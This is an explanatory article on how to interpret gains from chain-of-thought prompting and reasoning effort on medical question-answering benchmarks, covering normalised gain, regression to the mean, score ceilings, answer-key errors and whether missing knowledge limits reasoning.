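normalised gain = (new score − old score) / (highest attainable score − old score).

If the highest attainable score is 100%, this is the share of the old errors that the new method removed, after subtracting any new errors it introduced.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results with zero-shot CoT, from the prompt comparison by Aali and colleagues, show how much depends on the assumed maximum.

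| Benchmark | Direct → CoT | Gain | Normalised gain, maximum 100% | Normalised gain, maximum 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeadQA | 91.2% → 92.2% | 1.0 points | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| MedCalc-Bench | 21.0% → 35.3% | 14.3 points | 0.18 | 0.19 |

If we assume the highest achievable score is 100%, reasoning seems to have helped more on MedCalc-Bench than on HeadQA. If we assume it is 95%, reasoning seems to have helped more on HeadQA, because lowering the maximum by five points removes more than half of the room for improvement on HeadQA but only a sixteenth of it on MedCalc-Bench.

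The two tests may also have different maximum scores. The audit of MedCalc-Bench implies a maximum of about 73%, and the normalised gain on that test then becomes 0.27.

Dividing by a small number also magnifies random variation. Claude's one-point gain on HeadQA is ten questions out of 1,000. If exactly one of the two prompts produced the correct answer on 4% of the questions, the 95% interval for the gain would run from −0.2 to 2.2 points. With a maximum achievable score of 95%, the corresponding interval for the normalised gain would run from −0.06 to 0.59.

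The choice of scale can reverse a conclusion about reasoning. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 95.8% on MedQA, 4.8 points higher than GPT-4o, and beat it by about 26 points on the reasoning questions of MedXpertQA. The paper interprets this as a sign that GPT-5 improved most on complex reasoning. But GPT-4o was only 9.0 points short of a perfect score on MedQA, so GPT-5's 4.8-point improvement is a normalised gain of 0.54. If GPT-4o started at about 26% on MedXpertQA, as Thapa and colleagues found, the normalised gain there is about 0.36. Researchers who use normalised gain should therefore report the raw scores alongside it and justify the maximum score they chose.

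### Why weak models can seem to gain more

Suppose two models have a true accuracy of 50% with a simple prompt and 55% with a new method. On 80 cases, chance typically moves a score by 5.6 points, so one model might score 45% at baseline and the other 55%. If both then score 55% with the new method, the model that looked weaker at baseline appears to have gained ten points and the other nothing.

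This is regression to the mean. A score that is low partly through bad luck tends to be higher the next time, even if nothing has changed. The measured gain is

measured gain = true gain + *e*(new) − *e*(old),

where each *e* is the chance error in a score. Bad luck at baseline lowers the old score and raises the gain, so the two are negatively related even when a method helps every model equally.

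The size of the effect depends on how much the models really differ. If their true baseline scores have a standard deviation of τ and the chance errors are independent with a standard deviation of σ, each point of baseline score changes the expected gain by

−σ² / (τ² + σ²).

With τ = 10 points and σ = 5.6, this is −0.24. A model that starts ten points lower would appear to gain 2.4 points more by chance alone. The effect is smaller when both methods answer the same cases, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores.

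The weakest small models gained most in the multi-agent study by You and colleagues, but the test sets were small, so regression to the mean may explain part of that result. Comparing a method with whichever simple prompt happened to score lowest exaggerates gains in the same way.

Researchers can avoid the problem by splitting the cases at random, ranking the models by their baseline scores on one half, and measuring their gains on the other. This works because bad luck on the first half doesn't make a model more likely to have bad luck on the second.

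### How much room is left in the medical exams?

In September 2026, *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal) tested 14 models on 3,076 questions. Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus had the highest scores on MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched it on MedQA and MedMCQA and had the highest score on MedBullets, 89.1%.

| Test | An earlier high score | Best score, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
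| MedQA | 96.0% (o1-preview, 2024) | 94.7% |
| MedMCQA | 72.4% (GPT-4 with five examples, 2023) | 83.8% |
| PubMedQA | 81.8% (Med-PaLM 2 with a vote, 2023) | 81.6% |

The top MedQA score has not risen in two years and the top PubMedQA score has not risen in three, while models improved greatly on other tasks. This pattern is consistent with a ceiling on both tests, and the PubMedQA ceiling seems to be far below 100%. MedMCQA scores still distinguished new models from old ones. The study included no Claude or general-purpose Gemini models, so the best available scores may be slightly higher.

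Some of the remaining errors on MedQA come from flaws in the test. For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), the paper that introduced Google's Med-Gemini models, at least three US physicians answered each of the 1,273 test questions and checked the official answer. Committees of three physicians unanimously judged that 3.8% of the questions lacked necessary information such as a figure, 2.9% probably had a wrong answer key, and 0.7% had more than one correct answer.

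Removing the faulty questions raised Med-Gemini's accuracy only from 91.1% to 91.8%. These figures imply that the model matched the answer key on about four in five of the removed questions, and that about six in seven of its errors were on questions the physicians had not flagged. Faulty questions therefore explained little of its shortfall. When the researchers used a looser rule, a majority vote, they discarded up to 20.9% of the questions and accuracy rose to 92.9%.

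Answer-key errors matter more for today's models. A model that always gave the correct answer would disagree with the key on the 2.9% of questions that are mislabelled and score about 97%. The best scores are now within one to three points of that. A score well above 97%, such as 99%, would suggest that the model had learned the wrong answers from copies of the test.

Nananukul and Kejriwal used a method that takes less work to find suspect questions. They took the questions that all 12 of their main models missed and flagged those where at least eight chose the same wrong option. Such agreement can indicate an error in the answer key, but the models may also be making the same mistake, so a physician still has to decide which it is.

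The researchers also checked for memorisation by showing each model only the answer options and asking it to reconstruct the question. The strongest models reconstructed about one question in four, although a model can sometimes guess the question from distinctive options. Their accuracy held up on the questions they couldn't reconstruct, so memorisation probably doesn't explain most of their scores.

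The multiple-choice format explains more. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the answer options and had Claude Sonnet 5 grade the free-text answers, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because a question such as "Which of the following is not a cause?" makes little sense without its options. Still, a model that scores near the maximum on a multiple-choice test may not do so when the options are removed.

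### Removing the right answer from the list

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made 100 MedQA questions harder by replacing the correct answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the right choice for 68 of them. Six models answered the original and modified versions with a CoT prompt.

| Model | Original | Altered | Drop |
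|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 points |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 points |

DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash both got 63 of the original questions right, which seemed close to the maximum score. On the altered version, DeepSeek-R1 got 57 right and Gemini 2.0 Flash got 40, a large difference that their original scores did not show.

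Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely on familiar patterns more than on reasoning. The results fit that explanation, but the altered questions are also harder to answer by reasoning. A model can answer an ordinary question by picking the most plausible option, even when it is uncertain, but to choose "None of the other answers" it has to reject all three alternatives. Doctors might also score lower on the altered questions, and the study has no human comparison.

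The size of the drops is also uncertain. The published confidence intervals fit a test of 74 questions better than one of 68, so they need recalculating. DeepSeek-R1 got six fewer questions right. In an exact paired test, that gives *p* = 0.03 if no answer improved, but 0.07 if seven got worse and one improved. The four non-reasoning models lost 18 to 26 questions, which is too many to dismiss.

### Tests with more room

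MedXpertQA was the hardest of the automatically scored tests that Warner and colleagues ran. Their 61 models averaged about 24% on it. The large open models averaged only 29% and the smallest ones 15%, so size alone doesn't bring a model near a perfect score.

Models can still improve on other tests because these measure more than the final diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models received each case in stages and answered questions on topics including the differential diagnosis, tests, final diagnosis and management. For the differential, a model had to select every correct disease from a list and no others, and failure rates often exceeded 80%.

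Technology Networks' *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a reprinted press release, describes these failures as an inability to produce an appropriate differential, but a model failed a question if it made even one wrong choice. If a list had ten diseases and a model judged each correctly 85% of the time, independently, it would get the whole list right about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰). A review on the website Peter Attia MD puts accuracy on the differential at about 75% with partial credit. Models can still improve, but by much less than an 80% failure rate suggests.

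The study's summary measure, the PrIME-LLM score, needs similar care. The researchers plot a model's accuracy in the five areas as the corners of a pentagon and divide its area by that of a perfect pentagon. With accuracies *r*₁ to *r*₅, this works out as

score = (*r*₁*r*₂ + *r*₂*r*₃ + *r*₃*r*₄ + *r*₄*r*₅ + *r*₅*r*₁) / 5.

A model with the same accuracy *r* in every area scores *r*² on this measure, so accuracies of 81% and 90% become about 0.66 and 0.81, close to the published range of 0.64 to 0.78. Most of the wider spread comes from this squaring, although Rao and colleagues argue that the spread reveals differences that plain accuracy misses. The measure ranks the models almost identically to plain accuracy, with a correlation of 0.98.

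The scores also understate what these models can do, because the researchers left optional reasoning settings off. Since no doctors took the test, nobody knows the highest attainable score on the differential questions.

*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger benchmark, CPC-Bench. It draws on 7,102 case conferences that the *New England Journal of Medicine* has published since 1923, and its ten tasks include planning tests, interpreting images and finding the source of a medical claim. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 each scored 76% on the text tasks and 67% on the image tasks.

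One of its tasks reveals the case one event at a time. After the first event in the patient's history, o3 included the correct diagnosis in its list in 27% of 377 cases, and GPT-4o did so in 24%. By the fifth event, o3 had gained 28 points and GPT-4o 15. The reasoning model, o3, had almost no advantage until more of the case was revealed. The first event may not contain enough information for anyone to reach the diagnosis, so part of the gap between the starting scores and 100% may be impossible to close.

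The grader might also keep a perfect model from scoring 100%. GPT-4.1 decided whether the right diagnosis was on the list, and it agreed with physicians 86% of the time.

Models from 2026 still have room to improve on interactive tests. *KlinikeBench* (2026) gives separate scores for diagnosis, tool use and the questions a doctor must ask, along with a strict pass rate. Claude Opus 5 got 90.7% of the diagnoses right but passed only 29.4% of cases under the strict rule, while GPT-6 Astra got 87.4% right and passed 24.3%. Both scored lowest on tool use, at 44.1% and 39.3%, so a prompt that improved only the diagnosis would do little for the strict pass rate.

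*ClinDEF* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) generated new patients from a database of diseases and symptoms, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the cases. Each model had up to 15 turns to question a simulated patient and order tests. The 15 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, correctly diagnosed between 48% and 73% of patients.

### Does a larger reasoning budget help?

If a CoT instruction adds nothing because the model already reasons, letting it reason for longer might still help. *m1* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5 models on medical questions with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, then limiting how many tokens the models could use for reasoning.

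Accuracy rose with the reasoning budget and levelled off at about 4,000 tokens. Beyond that point it sometimes fell, which the researchers attribute to overthinking. But most of the reasoning in the models' training data was about 1,000 tokens long, and little of it exceeded 3,000. The models may never have learned to use a longer budget, so this result does not establish 4,000 tokens as a general limit for medicine.

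The same experiment shows that a model may still have room to improve even if CoT prompting makes little or no difference to its score. Each figure is an average over ten sets of questions.

| Model | Direct | CoT prompt | After training on 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.3% | 53.4% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 60.7% | 61.0% | 68.2% |

The CoT prompt raised the larger model's score by only 0.3 points, but training the model on 1,000 worked solutions raised it by more than seven. So few examples are unlikely to have taught it much medicine, and probably taught it to make better use of what it already knew. The small gain from the prompt therefore did not mean that the model was near its ceiling.

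GPT-5 has a reasoning-effort setting that changes how much the model reasons without changing the prompt. *Performance of GPT-5 Frontier Models in Ophthalmology Question Answering* (Antaki, Mikhail and colleagues, 2025) tested this setting on 260 questions from a paid question bank, which models are less likely to have seen in training.

| Model | Low effort | Medium | High | Net errors removed, low to high |
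|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.0% | 95.4% | 96.5% | 4 of 13 |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.7% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 4 of 19 |
| GPT-5 nano | 77.3% | 82.3% | 83.1% | 15 of 59 |

Nano gained almost four times as many points as GPT-5, but GPT-5 gained slightly more as a share of errors (0.31 against 0.25), so the results don't show that stronger models benefit less. A net gain of four questions could easily be chance, especially with only one run per setting.

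Antaki and colleagues dropped a fourth setting, minimal effort, after all three models did worst with it in a trial of 26 questions. That leaves out the most useful comparison, because minimal effort is the setting closest to no reasoning.

Extra reasoning effort can also fail to raise scores that have plenty of room to improve. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), GPT-5 diagnosed 25% of 50 difficult scans at low effort, 25% at medium and 26% at high, while the average response time rose from 10 to 66 seconds. Radiologists and trainees did much better on the same cases, so higher scores were possible. GPT-5 may have missed the abnormality in the image, in which case it would have had no finding to reason from. However, 50 cases are too few to rule out a gain of several percentage points.

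Larger budgets seem to help least with recall. In *GIM* (2026), a test of general problem-solving, going from medium to high effort improved logical reasoning by 0.26 log-odds and world knowledge by only about 0.12. For a question the model had a 50% chance of solving, those gains would raise the chance to roughly 56% and 53%.

*The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (Yang, Vrettos and colleagues, 2026) tested models that return a probability for each option in one step, without writing any text. On 32 medical tasks, ordinary generative models from the same families had 3 to 5 points higher balanced accuracy but took 11 to 76 times as long. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the fast models were built for such decisions. But one of them, with only 9.5 billion parameters, answered 93% of 1,089 English exam questions correctly without written reasoning. It scored 54%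 on the Yoruba version of those questions, so a model may be near its ceiling on a familiar exam only in English.

### When the model is missing a fact

Huang and colleagues also extended their models' reasoning by replacing each end-of-thinking marker with the word "Wait". This technique can help models correct mistakes in mathematics, but it did little to improve medical accuracy and sometimes turned a right answer into a wrong one. On a question about a girl with fused kidneys, a model correctly named the artery that stops such kidneys from rising into place. When forced to continue reasoning, it stated false anatomy and changed its answer.

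In another case, the small model trained on 1,000 examples wrote the longest reasoning of three models and still failed, because it had not learned which larger artery supplies the anterior ethmoidal artery. A 32B model and a 7B model trained on 23,000 examples had learned this and needed much less reasoning. These are single examples, but they show the pattern to look for, which is longer reasoning that keeps returning to the same false or missing fact.

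Giving a model access to the fact it needs is a stronger test. On CPC-Bench, o3 had to name the paper behind a medical claim, and its ten suggestions included the right one 27% of the time. Buckley and colleagues then tested CaBot, an agent that runs on o3 and can search a database of abstracts, and it found the right paper 54% of the time. Since the underlying model was the same, much of the original shortfall came from missing or inaccessible knowledge.

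Search also helped Med-Gemini on MedQA. When its sampled answers disagreed, the model wrote web queries to resolve the disagreement and answered again with the results in its prompt. Accuracy rose from 87.2% to 91.1% over successive rounds. Each round also gave the model new attempts, so a fair control would repeat the sampling without the search results.

When supplying a fact corrects a model's answer, the model may already have stored that fact but failed to retrieve it, as Calderon and colleagues found with general knowledge. Researchers can distinguish failed retrieval from missing knowledge by testing each missed question with reasoning off, with reasoning on, and with the fact in the prompt. If reasoning alone corrects the answer, the model had the knowledge. If only the added fact corrects it, a longer chain of thought is unlikely to help, and a reference text or a better-informed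 model is more promising.
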